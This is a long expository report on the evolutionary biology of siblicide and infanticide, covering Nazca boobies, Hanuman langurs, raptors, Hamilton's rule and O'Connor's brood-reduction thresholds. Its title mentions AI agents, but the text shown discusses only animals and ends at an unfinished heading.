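# Siblicide and infanticide in animals, and whether the same selection acts on AI agents

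## What siblicide and infanticide are, and how selection can favor them

Siblicide is the killing of an animal by its brother or sister, which may attack it, keep it from food or drive it out of the nest. Infanticide is the killing of dependent young by a member of their own species. In this report, the word alone means killing by an adult other than the parent. Both occur in insects, amphibians, birds and mammals. Biologists explain much of this killing as behavior that evolved because animals that killed left more descendants than they would have if they had not.

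Nazca boobies are large seabirds that nest on bare ground on Isla Española in the Galápagos. A pair raises only one chick at a time, but many females lay two eggs, and sometimes both hatch. The older chick then pecks the younger to death or pushes it out of the nest. According to *Female sexual agency and frequent extra-pair copulations, but no extra-pair paternity*, a study of a colony of about 10,000 birds, only one chick remains within days of the second hatching. The parents care for the survivor for another five or six months.

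Hanuman langurs are leaf-eating monkeys of South Asia. The primatologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy watched them in the early 1970s at Mount Abu in Rajasthan, where a typical troop had one breeding male and several females, and bachelor males regularly tried to overthrow the breeding male. Whenever one succeeded, nursing infants soon disappeared (Daly and Perry, 2022, *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors’ Progeny by Replacement Mates*). In *Revisiting Hrdy 1974* (Sridhar, 2018), Hrdy recalls one attack. A male she called Mug had stalked a mother and infant for days. One evening he caught the infant and ran along a school rooftop with it in his jaws while two old females charged at him.

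### Killing by siblings, by other adults and by parents

The Nazca booby practices obligate siblicide, meaning that one chick kills the other almost every time two hatch, whatever the food supply. Facultative siblicide happens in some broods and not in others, depending on conditions such as food. In the blue-footed booby, the senior chick (the first to hatch, which many papers call the A-chick) may hit the junior chick (the B-chick) only a few times a day for several weeks, then quickly escalate to a lethal rate of attack. *Avian Siblicide* (Mock, Drummond and Stinson, 1990) counts far more facultative species than obligate ones. According to *Broodmate aggression and life history variation in accipitrid birds of prey*, aggression between broodmates is rare or absent in most bird families but frequent among some large, long-lived carnivores (boobies, herons, pelicans and raptors). Among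 mammals, piglets use their eyeteeth to fight for the sow's most productive teats, and one pronghorn embryo skewers the embryo behind it with the tip of its tail.

Brood reduction is a wider term than siblicide and covers the loss of some but not all of the young in a brood through starvation or attack by siblings. In many species the weakest chick loses the competition for food and starves without being attacked. The line between starvation and siblicide is not sharp. Among great and cattle egrets, which kill siblings in about a third of nests, the older chicks drive the youngest away from its meals, so hunger and wounds both contribute to its death. Where the loss of one chick is routine, selection may still favor laying the extra egg as an insurance egg, one that yields a surviving chick mainly when the first egg or chick fails.

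Infanticide by adults can follow a takeover, in which newcomers replace a group's breeding male or males. A nursing langur does not ovulate, so if her infant dies, she becomes fertile again sooner. This shortens her inter-birth interval, the time between one birth and the next. A newcomer whose tenure (the time he keeps his position) will be short can therefore gain matings by killing an infant that another male sired. Biologists call this sexually selected infanticide, after Darwin's term for selection through competition over mates.

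White stork parents also sometimes kill one of their own chicks. A parent that cannot raise all its young may leave more descendants by giving up one of them early. The theory depends on how closely the killer is related to the victim, which differs among the three kinds of killer.

### How a tendency to kill can spread

Natural selection acts on a behavior when animals differ in it, offspring partly inherit the difference, and the difference affects how many descendants an animal leaves. Small advantages are enough. If animals with a tendency leave 5 percent more descendants per generation than animals without it, the ratio of the first group to the second grows more than elevenfold in fifty generations. Selection can favor killing even if the killer doesn't know what it gains.

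Selection can favor infanticide even when it doesn't benefit the species. A langur troop would lose fewer young if all its males spared infants. But if one male in that population killed infants after a takeover, and so sired more of his own during his tenure, he would pass on his tendency to kill more often than the other males passed on theirs to spare.

Inheritance is the hardest of these conditions to demonstrate in wild monkeys. Hrdy told Sridhar that by 1980 evidence had begun to appear that infanticide is heritable in rodents, which supports the general claim but is not direct evidence about langurs. Moore (1999), in *Population density, social pathology, and behavioral ecology*, doubts that genes need to specify infanticide in detail, since a simple tendency such as hostility toward strange males could produce the same regular pattern in a predictable social setting. If he is right,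 selection has acted on the simple tendency, which leads to infanticide when a stranger takes over a troop with many nursing mothers.

An animal's fitness, in the simplest sense, is the number of offspring it produces that reach adulthood. That measure leaves out relatives, who carry copies of the same genes. Relatedness, written *r*, is how much more likely than chance two individuals are to share a gene by descent. A gene in one chick came from one of its parents, and that parent had an even chance of passing the same copy to a full sibling, so *r* between full siblings is one half. Half siblings share only one parent. The chance that the gene came from that parent is one half, and the chance that the parent passed the same copy to the half sibling is also one half, so *r* is one quarter. Clones have an *r* of 1.

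In 1964, the British biologist William D. Hamilton extended the measure of fitness to include relatives. Inclusive fitness is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives weighted by relatedness. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* separates direct fitness, the change a behavior makes to the actor's own number of offspring, from indirect fitness, the change it makes to the offspring of others. Hamilton's definition starts with the adult offspring an individual actually produces, removes the effects of its neighbors' help or harm, then adds the individual's own effects on those neighbors, each multiplied by *r*. Without the subtraction, a chick that survives thanks to an aunt's help would be counted twice, in full for its parent and in part for the aunt.

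Hamilton's rule follows. Selection favors a costly act toward a relative when relatedness times the relative's gain exceeds the actor's cost:

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative raises because of the act, and *c* is the number the actor gives up. Suppose a bird helps to feed its full sister's brood. As a result, it raises one fewer chick of its own, and the sister raises three more than she would have alone. Then *rb* is 1.5, *c* is 1, and helping spreads. Counting gene copies gives the same answer. The lost chick would have had a one-half chance of carrying any particular gene of the helper's, and each of the three extra nieces and nephews has a one-quarter chance, so the helper loses 0.5 expected copies and gains 0.75. For a half sister, *rb* falls to 0.75, and selection no longer favors helping.

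In this simple form, the rule assumes that costs and benefits add together. Biologists still argue about how far it holds beyond that case. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) proposes a set of nested rules for the different ways an animal's fitness can depend on its own behavior and that of others. In a nest, the value of one more fish to a chick depends on how many siblings are begging beside it, so a single *b* and a single *c* for a whole species are rough averages.

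Biologists usually use Hamilton's theory to explain helping, but as Mock and colleagues point out, it also specifies the limits of selfishness. An animal that harms a relative reduces its own inclusive fitness in proportion to their relatedness, *r*. For Nazca booby nestmates, *r* is one half. Females in the Española colony often copulate with males other than their mates, but the study found no chicks from those copulations, so nestmates are full siblings. A langur male new to a troop is usually not closely related to its infants, so their deaths reduce his inclusive fitness little or not at all. The main disadvantages to him are the risk of injury and the effort.

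### What a killer can gain

Hrdy (1979), in *Infanticide among animals*, concluded that infanticide has no single explanation. She listed four ways a killer, whether a parent or not, can gain: using the infant as a resource, removing a competitor, sparing a parent the burden of an ill-timed, handicapped or surplus infant, and winning access to the other sex's investment in young. The expected killer, victim and timing differ for each. The table lists them, with separate entries for removing a competitor of the killer and removing a competitor of its young.

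| Gain | Expected killer | Expected victim | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parental food | A brother or sister, usually the older one | The youngest of the brood or litter | While both depend on the parents; in many species only when food is short |
| A mate's fertility | A newcomer that did not sire the young | Unweaned young, whose death makes the mother fertile sooner | Soon after a takeover |
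| A breeding place or food for its own young | An adult that is breeding or about to breed | The young of neighbors or groupmates | When sites or food are scarce |
| A meal | Any animal strong enough | Small, unguarded young, and rarely close kin | Whenever a chance comes, more often in hunger |
| More care for a parent's other offspring | The parent | A weak, ill-timed or surplus offspring | Early, before the parent has spent much on it |

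These expectations can be tested. If a male regularly killed weaned juveniles, it would be hard to explain this as a way to make their mothers fertile sooner, because the mothers have already stopped nursing. A killer that leaves the body uneaten probably did not kill for food. Mock and colleagues apply this second test across the animal kingdom. Most siblicidal insects and amphibians, such as spadefoot toad tadpoles, eat the victim at once, but birds and mammals rarely do. They infer that a chick or piglet kills its siblings to get a larger share of parental care. Siblings can also compete for the chance to breed. Male fig wasps kill their brothers just after hatching, when the group has room for only one breeding male.

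An animal can gain in several of these ways at once. A tadpole that eats its broodmate, for example, gets a meal and loses a rival. Hrdy also included a class of killing that benefits nobody, which she called nonadaptive or "pathological". If a pattern of killing belonged in that class, one would expect the deaths to depend little on kinship, age or the mother's condition.

### From pathology to strategy

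In the 1940s and 1950s the Oxford ornithologist David Lack asked why birds often lay more eggs than they can raise. He argued that parents must settle the number of eggs before they know how much food the season will bring, so they lay one or two extra and start incubating before they finish laying. The last chick hatches late and small, and in a poor season it is the one that dies. *Long-term insights into who benefits from brood reduction* reports that Lack's hypothesis remains uncertain. Hamilton's 1964 papers showed that selection on a behavior depends on its effects on relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. In 1974 Robert Trivers applied this idea within the family as parent-offspring conflict. A parent is equally related to all its young, but each offspring is more related to itself than to its siblings, so an offspring gains by taking more than it is best for the parent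 to give. According to *Agonism and dominance in nestling birds*, the next two decades of field studies of fighting nestlings drew on Hamilton and Trivers.

Hrdy's langur paper appeared in the same year, and in it she rejected the idea she had taken to India. In 1962 John Calhoun had described rats that he let breed in connected pens, with unlimited food and water, until each room held about 80 adults. Infanticide, cannibalism and neglect of the young followed, which Calhoun called "social pathology" and attributed to crowding. Hrdy had heard that langurs at high densities killed infants, and she expected to document the same disorder in the wild. She gave the idea up after her first short season in 1971, because males likely to be the fathers of a troop's infants tolerated them and the attacks came from males who had entered from outside. In the 1974 paper she proposed that killing infants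 let an incoming male "use his short reign over a troop more efficiently".

Many of Hrdy's colleagues refused to believe it. Time's *Animals That Kill Their Young* contrasted her langurs with the traditional picture of animals acting to ensure the group's survival, and letters to *American Scientist* questioned whether normal monkeys could behave this way. Others blamed human interference at the study sites. Hrdy later granted one fair criticism, that her tables had not separated infants that vanished from infants whose deaths someone had seen, and she added "or missing" by hand to the reprints she mailed out. Daly and Perry nevertheless judge that the view of the killings as pathological "never fit the facts very well", because the attacks were selective and well timed, and because males of several species stalked their victims and killed them calmly. They see no serious controversy left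 about the hypothesis for various wild species, although Hrdy told Sridhar that quite a few social scientists remain skeptical.

Crowding was still part of the explanation. Moore reexamined Calhoun's published charts and found that the male rats' choice of sleeping pen could be explained by competition. Dominant males held the pens they could defend, and how many they could hold depended on the number of rivals. He then compared counts of langur troops from many sites and concluded that the number of males per troop, and hence the incidence of infanticide, appears to depend on population density. On his account, density affects infanticide by changing how males compete for troops, so the link doesn't require any disorder in the monkeys.

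## When killing a sibling raises the killer's fitness

A chick that kills its nestmate gets more food but loses a relative. Whether the killing raises its inclusive fitness depends on three probabilities: the senior chick's chance of surviving alone in the nest (*S*), its chance of surviving beside a living junior (*T*), and the junior's chance of surviving if the senior spares it (*J*).

### The condition for the senior chick and for its parents

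A senior that kills has only its own survival to count, which is *S*. A senior that spares the junior has its own survival, *T*, plus the junior's, *J*, discounted by their relatedness. Killing therefore pays when *S* is greater than *T* + *rJ*, or

*S* − *T* > *r* × *J*

This is Hamilton's rule with sparing as the costly act, which costs the senior *S* − *T* and gives the junior *J*.

A parent is equally related to both chicks, so their survival counts equally toward its fitness. It can expect *S* survivors if the senior kills the junior and *T* + *J* otherwise, so the killing benefits the parent only when *S* − *T* > *J*.

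Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 0.60, *T* is 0.40 and *J* is 0.30. Killing raises the senior's own chance of survival by 0.20. Between full siblings *rJ* is 0.15, so the senior gains more than it loses. The parents lose, because they average 0.60 survivors instead of 0.70. The table keeps *T* and *J* fixed and varies *S*, so that the increase in the senior's own chance (*S* − *T*) is 0.10, 0.20 or 0.35.

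| Senior's gain, *S* − *T* | Full sibling (needs more than 0.15) | Half sibling (needs more than 0.075) | Clone (needs more than 0.30) | Parent of both chicks (needs more than 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Loses by the killing | Gains | Loses | Loses |
| 0.20 | Gains | Gains | Loses | Loses |
| 0.35 | Gains | Gains | Gains | Gains |

Selection favors killing by a half sibling at a smaller gain than a full sibling would need. A clone has the same threshold as the parent because its nestmate's survival counts as much as its own. Mixed paternity can also create a conflict of interest between the parents. The mother's threshold stays at 0.30, but a male that sired only the senior chick gains from the junior's death whenever *S* is greater than *T*.

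Mock and colleagues pointed out that mating outside the pair raises the potential benefit of selfishness, and they asked whether chicks can tell half siblings from full ones. If chicks can't, selection depends on average relatedness in the population. Where one nestmate in five is a half sibling, average *r* is 0.45, and the threshold in the example falls only from 0.15 to 0.135.

*J* covers every way a spared junior might survive. Mock and colleagues separate the junior's insurance value, which it has if an older sibling dies, from its extra value, which it has if the whole brood survives. In great egrets, the whole brood survived in 15 to 23 percent of nests. The youngest survived after an older sibling died in 0 to 48 percent of nests, depending on brood size. A senior that kills on the first day gives up both kinds of value.

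### O'Connor's thresholds

In 1978 the ornithologist Raymond O'Connor extended the comparison to the victim. If the junior lives, its inclusive fitness is its own survival plus its sibling's, discounted by their relatedness, or *J* + *rT*. If it dies, it has only *rS*, its share in a better-fed sibling. Dying raises the junior's inclusive fitness when *r*(*S* − *T*) is greater than *J*. For full siblings, the senior's gain, *S* − *T*, must be more than twice *J*.

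The three thresholds for full siblings are half of *J* for the senior, *J* for the parents and twice *J* for the victim. LaBranche (1998) writes in *An Application of O'Connor's Brood-Reduction Model* that as the difference in survival between larger and smaller broods grows, selection favors siblicide first, then killing or neglect by the parents, and finally what she calls suicide.

The senior and its parents disagree whenever the senior's gain lies between *rJ* and *J*. In the example, this range is 0.15 to 0.30 for full siblings and 0.075 to 0.30 for half siblings. For clones, the senior, its parents and the victim all have the same threshold, so there is no such range.

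Researchers dispute how much this disagreement matters in real nests. According to Lougheed and Anderson's *Parent blue-footed boobies suppress siblicidal behavior of offspring*, O'Connor expected conflict at intermediate levels of food shortage, where the senior chick would cut off care for the junior sooner than the parents would. Later theorists doubted that this conflict was important, and observers rarely saw parents interfere, which fits those doubts. Lougheed and Anderson reply that hardly anyone had studied what parents do in nests where no killing happens, and their own experiment suggests that some parents hold their chicks back.

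### From food to survival

The thresholds are easier to apply to chicks competing for food if survival is treated as a function of how much each chick eats. In 1989 Parker, Mock and Lamey modeled a senior chick that controls how much of the food it takes. It gains by eating more only until the next mouthful would add half as much to its own survival as to a full sibling's. Parents would prefer an even split. When food is plentiful, the senior soon gets close to its best chance of survival, so it leaves a good deal for its siblings.

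An invented survival curve shows how O'Connor's order follows from this. Suppose a chick dies if it gets one unit of food or less, and otherwise survives with probability 1 − e^−(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of units it gets. Its chance of survival then rises steeply at first and levels off. Suppose also that the chicks are full siblings, that the parents bring the same amount of food however many chicks they have, and that the senior divides it as described.

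| Food for the brood | *S* | *T* | *J* | *S* − *T* | Who gains if the junior dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 units | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.17 | Nobody |
| 3.5 units | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 | The senior |
| 3.2 units | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.28 | The senior and the parents |
| 2.9 units | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.30 | The senior, the parents and the junior itself |

From the best case to the worst, the junior's chance of surviving falls by 0.49, while the senior's gain from killing rises by only 0.13. Killing raises the senior's fitness when food drops below about 3.9 units, and the parents' fitness when it drops below about 3.3. Between those two food levels, parents would gain by stopping the attack if they could.

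Forbes (1989), in *Environmental Variability and Genotypic Conflicts During Reproduction in Families of Ospreys*, calculated thresholds of the same kind for broods of one and two. In his model, no chick can live on less than 1.0 unit, and the junior chick can survive only when the supply exceeds 2.4 units. The senior does better alone until the supply reaches 3.8 units. Between 2.4 and 3.8 units, the senior therefore gains by killing a junior that might have lived.

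Food also varies from year to year, and a chick may have to act before it can tell what kind of year it is in. Forbes concluded that seniors should be averse to risk, and that selection can favor killing every time even if most years bring enough food for two. The invented curve gives the same result. Killing lowers the senior's inclusive fitness by about 0.13 in a year with 4.5 units of food and raises it by about 0.25 in a year with 2.9 units. A senior that must decide at hatching therefore gains on average by killing if slightly more than one year in three is bad. With that mix of years, the average supply is still just above 3.9 units, the level at which sparing would become the better choice if every year were the same.

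If delay had no drawbacks, a senior sibling would do even better to wait and see. Mock and colleagues name two drawbacks: the junior eats food in the meantime, and it grows stronger, making it harder to attack and more likely to win. They expect a senior to kill once its own survival looks secure and there is too little food for both.

### The cost of attack, future siblings and larger broods

The simple condition leaves out the effort and danger of the attack. If attacking lowers the senior's survival by *c*, killing raises the killer's fitness only when *S* − *T* > *rJ* + *c*. In the first example, a *c* of 0.06 would be enough to make killing a full sibling lower the killer's fitness. *Broodmate aggression and life history variation in accipitrid birds of prey* lists energy use, risk and lost opportunity as the downsides of aggression. When Mock and colleagues reviewed the field in 1990,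 nobody had settled how the energy used in fighting compares with the energy used in begging. A large size difference between the chicks should keep *c* low, since uneven fights are short and seldom hurt both birds.

Killing a chick can also lead to more siblings in the future, because parents with one chick fewer may work less, survive better and raise more young in later years. Let *F* be the expected number of extra future offspring. The parents gain from the killing when *S* − *T* + *F* > *J*, and the senior gains when *S* − *T* + *rF* > *rJ*, provided the future chicks will be as closely related to it as the junior is. With *F* at 0.10 in the first example, the senior's threshold falls from 0.15 to 0.10 and the parents' from 0.30 to 0.20, so the range of disagreement narrows by a third. In a game-theoretical model in Forbes's thesis, conflict over brood size likewise fell once he included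 the toll of reproduction on the parents.

Parents may deliver less food after a killing, which leaves less for the survivor, so a larger *F* may come with a smaller *S*. In some of the cases Forbes modeled, the senior would gain by killing if the parents changed nothing, but does better by sparing its sibling because the parents would readjust. How often this matters depends on the species. According to Mock and colleagues, golden eagles bring the same amount of food regardless of the number of chicks, so the survivor would get the victim's whole share.

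Mock and Forbes (1994), in *Life-History Consequences of Avian Brood Reduction*, compared parents that try to raise every chick with parents that let the brood shrink. In good years, parents that try to raise every chick produce 1.0 unit of young, and parents that let the brood shrink produce 0.9. In bad years, they produce 0.5 and 0.6 respectively. If good and bad years are equally common, both kinds of parents raise the same number of young on average. Mock and Forbes then assumed that trying to raise every chick in a bad year lowers the parents' chance of surviving to the next year.

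The effect depends heavily on how long the birds live. A bird that survives each year with probability *s* breeds for an average of 1/(1 − *s*) seasons. Suppose raising a larger brood lowers a parent's annual survival by 0.04 in bad years, and half of all years are bad. A seabird's average survival then falls from 0.95 to 0.93, which shortens its expected breeding life from 20 seasons to about 14. A songbird's falls from 0.50 to 0.48, which shortens its breeding life by less than a tenth of a season. Long-lived parents therefore have much more to gain from a smaller brood in a bad year.

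*Broodmate aggression and life history variation in accipitrid birds of prey* compared 65 species of eagles, hawks and their relatives, and its results fit this reasoning. Aggression between broodmates was more intense in species with small clutches and infrequent feeding. It was more closely associated with a slow life history (high adult survival and restrained parental effort) than with food limitation, and it was not associated with adult body mass. The evidence is correlational, and the study had feeding rates for only 35 of the species. It also can't separate the benefit to future siblings from other advantages of a slow life history, such as the benefit to a chick of fledging in better condition when it must later compete for a breeding site.

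In larger broods a killer gains less. If the chicks share the food evenly, killing one of two doubles the survivor's share, but killing one of five raises each remaining share by only a quarter. LaBranche's version of O'Connor's model gives thresholds for full siblings in a brood of any size *B*, on the assumption that all its members have the same chance of surviving. The death of one chick pays when it multiplies the survival of each of the others by more than

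- (*B* + 1)/*B* for a survivor,
- *B*/(*B* − 1) for the parents,
- (*B* + 1)/(*B* − 1) for the victim.

For two chicks the figures are 1.5, 2 and 3, which match the simple condition when *T* equals *J*. For five chicks they are 1.2, 1.25 and 1.5. If survival rose in exact proportion to food, killing one of two chicks would double the survivor's chance of surviving, well above the 1.5-fold increase the killer needs. Killing one of five would raise each survivor's chance 1.25-fold, only slightly above the required 1.2. Even a small loss of fitness from attacking would use up that margin, and the killer alone would bear the loss while three other survivors shared the benefit.

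A dominant chick gains less food from killing a sibling as the brood grows, according to theorists cited in the raptor study, including Godfray and Harper, who modeled siblicide in 1990. Siblicide is also harder in a large brood because the chick has more rivals to subdue. Both effects make siblicide more likely in small broods.

### Testing the condition

The condition would fail as an explanation if seniors regularly killed where *S* − *T* is less than *rJ*, even after researchers allowed for future siblings, or if they regularly spared juniors where *S* − *T* clearly exceeds *rJ* plus the cost of attack. A single killing in a year of plenty would be weak evidence against it, because a chick acts on imperfect cues and selection works on the average result. A fair test needs measured values for the terms, because adding terms afterward makes it easier to fit any outcome.

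The most direct test would be to remove the junior from randomly chosen nests and leave it in others. If seniors without a junior survived no better, killing for food could not raise the killer's fitness. Estimating *J* would require a third set of nests where the experimenter protected the junior from attack.

LaBranche could not experiment on red-cockaded woodpeckers because they are endangered, so she used 1980–1989 nest records from a study of about 200 groups in North Carolina. For each year, she calculated the daily death rate in broods of each size, then compared the difference between one size and the next with O'Connor's thresholds. For a brood of four and a nestling period of 26 days, the thresholds are about 0.9 percentage points a day for a surviving chick, 1.1 for the parents and 2.0 for the victim.

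In broods of four, the difference reached the siblicide threshold in one year and passed the parents' threshold in two others. In the remaining seven years it was below all three thresholds. Broods of two and three never reached any of them. Broods of five were so rare that she could calculate rates in only four years, and the results were erratic. In 1982 the difference was large enough for even the victim to gain, while in 1985 and 1986 broods of five survived better than broods of four.

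This is weak support. The model predicted an advantage to a smaller brood mainly in the largest broods, as one would expect, but young chicks also died in the typical pattern of brood reduction in years when it predicted no advantage. LaBranche suggests that brood reduction may not explain the early deaths at all, that selection may favor it only in some years, or that the model may be too crude to detect such selection. She leans toward the last explanation and suspects that selection for brood reduction is frequent. She couldn't see whether chicks attacked each other because the nests are in tree cavities, but she thinks it more likely that they jostled for position and food.

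Anyone measuring these terms would face several of LaBranche's difficulties. No chick grows up both alone and with a sibling, so researchers have to estimate *S* and *T* from different nests, whose parents and territories also differ. If better parents lay more eggs, their large broods will survive unusually well, and the benefit of a smaller brood will look smaller than it is. LaBranche thinks her estimates are too low for this reason.

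The formulas for daily death rates also assume that the risk is constant throughout the nestling period. For *Temporal Patterns in Pre-Fledgling Survival and Brood Reduction in an Osprey Colony*, Hagan (1986) checked osprey nests in coastal North Carolina every week for two seasons and found that survival dropped sharply two to three weeks after hatching, apparently when food ran short. In the woodpeckers, most deaths came in the first six days.

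Counting chicks when they leave the nest misses what happens to them afterward. LaBranche found in earlier work that the heaviest woodpecker nestlings were the most likely to survive their first winter and to breed. Mock and Forbes describe an experiment on magpies in which the researcher replaced dying or evicted chicks so that broods could not shrink. The young then survived less well after leaving the nest. *F* is even harder to measure, because it requires following the parents for years. Mock and Forbes considered 30 field experiments on hatching intervals, and only three had measured how much food the parents brought.

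*J* is hard to estimate because in most nests the senior's attacks lower the junior's survival below what it would be if the junior were spared. Using the observed survival rate therefore makes killing look more beneficial to the senior than it is. The bias is worst in species whose seniors almost always kill, because researchers have hardly any spared juniors to count unless they separate the chicks.

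## Boobies and eagles that kill siblings whatever the food supply

At least 22 bird species in eight families often lay two or more eggs but typically raise only one chick, according to *Insurance Eggs versus Additional Eggs* (Tershy, Breese and Croll, 2000). In some of these species, the older chick kills the younger within days of hatching. The Nazca booby is the best-studied case, because the biologist David Anderson and his colleagues have followed nests in the Isla Española colony since 1984. Their early papers call the birds masked boobies, because ornithologists had not yet classed the Galápagos population as a separate species.

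### How the senior chick kills

A female Nazca booby lays her two eggs five or six days apart and starts incubating the first one immediately, so the chicks hatch days apart too. Anderson (1989), in *The Role of Hatching Asynchrony in Siblicidal Brood Reduction*, found that the older chick, the senior, weighed on average two and a half times as much as the junior on the day the junior hatched. The nest is only a scrape on open ground, and the senior pushes the junior out of it. In 94 of 96 broods the junior was gone within ten days, usually within two. Outside the scrape a hatchling soon dies of exposure or is killed by a predator. Juniors crawled back more often on cloudy days than on sunny ones.

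*Contributions of marginal offspring to reproductive success* (Humphries, Arevalo and colleagues, 2005) describes 29 two-chick broods that observers watched from a few meters away during all daylight hours. One chick died in every brood, usually when the junior was about two days old, and the parents did not prevent the deaths. In one brood the senior died because it could not feed properly. In 25 of the other 28, the observers saw the senior eject the junior at least once, and one junior was ejected 22 times before it died. Frigatebirds ate seven of the dead or dying juniors and crabs ate six. Three juniors died inside the scrape, of cold, starvation and crushing by a parent. Others starved in hiding places or vanished overnight.

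In Verreaux's eagle, which older papers call the black eagle, the older chick kills its sibling in the nest. The female lays her eggs three or four days apart and starts incubating at once. Mock and colleagues cite a 1978 record by Gargett in which the senior eaglet pecked its sibling 1,569 times during the three days the junior lived. In a post on the Explore nature blog, Fitz retells a case, possibly the same one, from a book by Douglas Mock. The senior attacked within hours of the junior's hatching and also took the food. When the junior died after three days, it weighed 18 grams less than when it hatched. According to the BDI's *Siblicide and cainism*, a web article on African birds, the killing happens whether or not the parents could find enough food for both. "Cainism", after the biblical Cain, who killed his brother, is an older name for such killing among raptors.

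There is much less evidence for eagles than for boobies. *Sibling Aggression and Mortality Among Nestling Eagles*, a 1970s note in the journal *Ibis*, reports that although many people had seen golden eagle chicks fight, nobody had watched the whole sequence from a hide, from hatching to the younger chick's disappearance. It then describes two such sequences. Most raptors nest far apart, so a description of a species is sometimes based on a handful of broods.

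Humphries and colleagues had records of 1,901 Nazca booby nests in which two chicks were alive together. Only one nest still had both chicks when their feathers were nearly fully grown, and the smaller chick was so weak that it almost certainly died before it could live on its own.

### Why parents lay an egg whose chick will die

A second egg can be worth laying if the first often fails to hatch. Let *p* be the chance that an egg hatches, and suppose the two eggs fail independently. The chance of having no chick is 1 − *p* with one egg and (1 − *p*)² with two, so the second egg lowers that chance by *p*(1 − *p*).

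Wake Forest University, where Anderson worked on the boobies, puts their hatching rate at about 60 percent, compared with about 90 percent in other species. At 60 percent, a second egg cuts the share of nests where no egg hatches from 40 percent to 16 percent. Both eggs hatch in 36 percent of nests, and in those the younger chick dies. At 90 percent, a second egg would cut failure only from 10 percent to 1 percent, and both eggs would hatch in 81 percent of nests. A second egg thus prevents total failure in 24 of every 100 nests at the lower hatching rate, but in only 9 at the higher rate.

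The sum overstates the benefit because eggs in the same nest tend to fail together. Tershy and colleagues followed 127 two-egg clutches of brown boobies on San Pedro Mártir, an island in the Gulf of California. Sixty-three percent of the eggs hatched, close to the Nazca booby figure, so assuming that eggs fail independently gives a clear prediction.

| Outcome for a two-egg clutch | If eggs failed independently | In the 127 nests |
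|---|---|---|
| Both eggs hatch | 39.7% | 49.6% |
| One egg hatches | 46.6% | 26.8% |
| Neither egg hatches | 13.7% | 23.6% |

Most of the lost eggs disappeared, mainly to gulls and ravens, and a gull that finds an unguarded nest can take both eggs. The first-laid egg failed in 37 percent of nests. The second egg reduced total hatching failure by about 13 percentage points, little more than half the reduction expected if the eggs failed independently. The Nazca booby data probably contain the same pattern. If each egg had an independent 60 percent chance of hatching, both would hatch in 43 percent of the clutches that produce any chick. Humphries and colleagues recorded 2,799 such clutches, and both eggs hatched in 70 percent of them, so either failures cluster or eggs in two-egg clutches hatch better than the average egg.

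In 326 of the 2,799 Nazca booby clutches, or 11.6 percent, the second egg produced a junior that outlived a failed senior. In 230 of these the senior's egg never hatched, in 72 the senior died before the junior hatched, and in only 24 did the senior die after the junior hatched. Of the 230 juniors whose senior never hatched, 54 percent survived until their feathers had almost fully grown.

These replacements would benefit the parents less if juniors were inferior birds. Humphries and colleagues compared juniors and seniors whose sibling egg had failed. The two groups survived equally well, reached the same size and were equally likely to return to the colony as adults. Apparently a junior's only handicap is hatching second, beside a stronger sibling.

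In an earlier test, in 1990, Anderson compared species across the booby and gannet family. According to Humphries and colleagues, an egg takes about the same effort to produce in most of these species, but only those with poor hatching success lay an extra one, which fits the insurance hypothesis. Tershy and colleagues report from the same paper that, in eight species that overproduce eggs, between 2 and 22 percent of fledglings came from second eggs in nests where the first egg had failed.

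Comparisons of natural one-egg and two-egg nests can mislead, because females that lay two eggs may simply be better parents. To avoid this problem, Anderson and Clifford (2001), in *Experimental demonstration of the insurance value of extra eggs*, added an egg to some natural one-egg clutches of Nazca boobies and removed an egg from some natural two-egg clutches. The enlarged clutches produced more hatchlings and fledglings than untouched one-egg clutches, and the reduced clutches produced fewer of both than untouched two-egg clutches. No pair fledged more than one chick, so the extra egg must have helped by replacing an egg or chick that failed. Because adding and removing eggs had opposite effects, the result is hard to attribute to the quality of the parents.

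Other possible benefits of a second egg are small. Nazca boobies don't eat the victims. In more than 15 person-years at the colony, researchers saw hundreds of ejections but never saw a parent or sibling eat a hatchling, and a hatchling's 40 to 50 grams would add little to the 300 to 500 grams a booby eats each day. Neighbors sometimes adopt a stray egg or chick, but only about 5 of the 2,799 clutches gained a surviving offspring that way. The fight might also show parents which chick is better, but the junior could have outcompeted the senior in at most ten of the 1,901 broods. The researchers had direct evidence for only one of these, in which the junior threw its sibling out at the age of 23 days.

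About half of female Nazca boobies lay only one egg, though all should lay two if a second egg is worth having. Food seems to limit some of them. Clifford and Anderson (2001), in *Food limitation explains most clutch size variation in the Nazca booby*, gave 49 females at least 200 grams of mullet twice a day and left 50 others unfed. Of the fed females, 92 percent laid two eggs, compared with 70 percent of the unfed ones. Townsend and Anderson (2007), in *Production of insurance eggs in Nazca boobies*, used eight years of records to compare two explanations. Either a second egg lowers a female's later performance, so some do better without it, or intrinsically better females lay two. Humphries and colleagues, studying the same colony, report support for the second explanation. Pairs that lay two eggs are also more likely to raise a hatchling to independence, and females tend to lay the same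 number each year.

The insurance hypothesis is less convincing for some eagles. Wahlberg's eagle is also siblicidal, and if insurance governed clutch size, extra eggs should be more common where hatching often fails, particularly in dense populations. *Why don't all siblicidal eagles lay insurance eggs?* (1997) found neither pattern. The hypothesis explains the function of an extra egg well, but it is less useful for predicting which species lay a second egg.

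### Whether brown boobies kill every time

Ornithologists have listed the brown booby among the obligate killers since the 1960s, but Tershy and colleagues suggest that it may be a facultative killer, at least in some populations, with the older chick tolerating a sibling only when food is very plentiful. Over three seasons on San Pedro Mártir, 100 two-egg nests fledged at least one chick, and 7 of them fledged two. The share that fledged two ranged from zero in the worst year to 21 percent in the best. Earlier counts from two Pacific atolls, where the sea has less food, gave about 1 and 3 percent.

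Humphries and colleagues instead distinguish the behavior from its result. A chick may attack its sibling persistently whatever it has eaten, yet fail to kill it when the parents bring enough food to keep the victim strong. On that view, the seniors on San Pedro Mártir could be as aggressive as any Nazca booby but kill less often. Deciding between the two readings would require observing whether well-fed seniors attack less. Tershy and colleagues visited nests to count survivors and saw attacks only occasionally, so their data cannot settle the question. A common working rule calls a species obligate if bullying by the senior kills at least 90 percent of juniors, and the brown booby may meet that threshold in most years. American white pelicans also meet it, with both chicks surviving in 1 of 94 two-chick broods.

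### Why the senior does not wait for hunger

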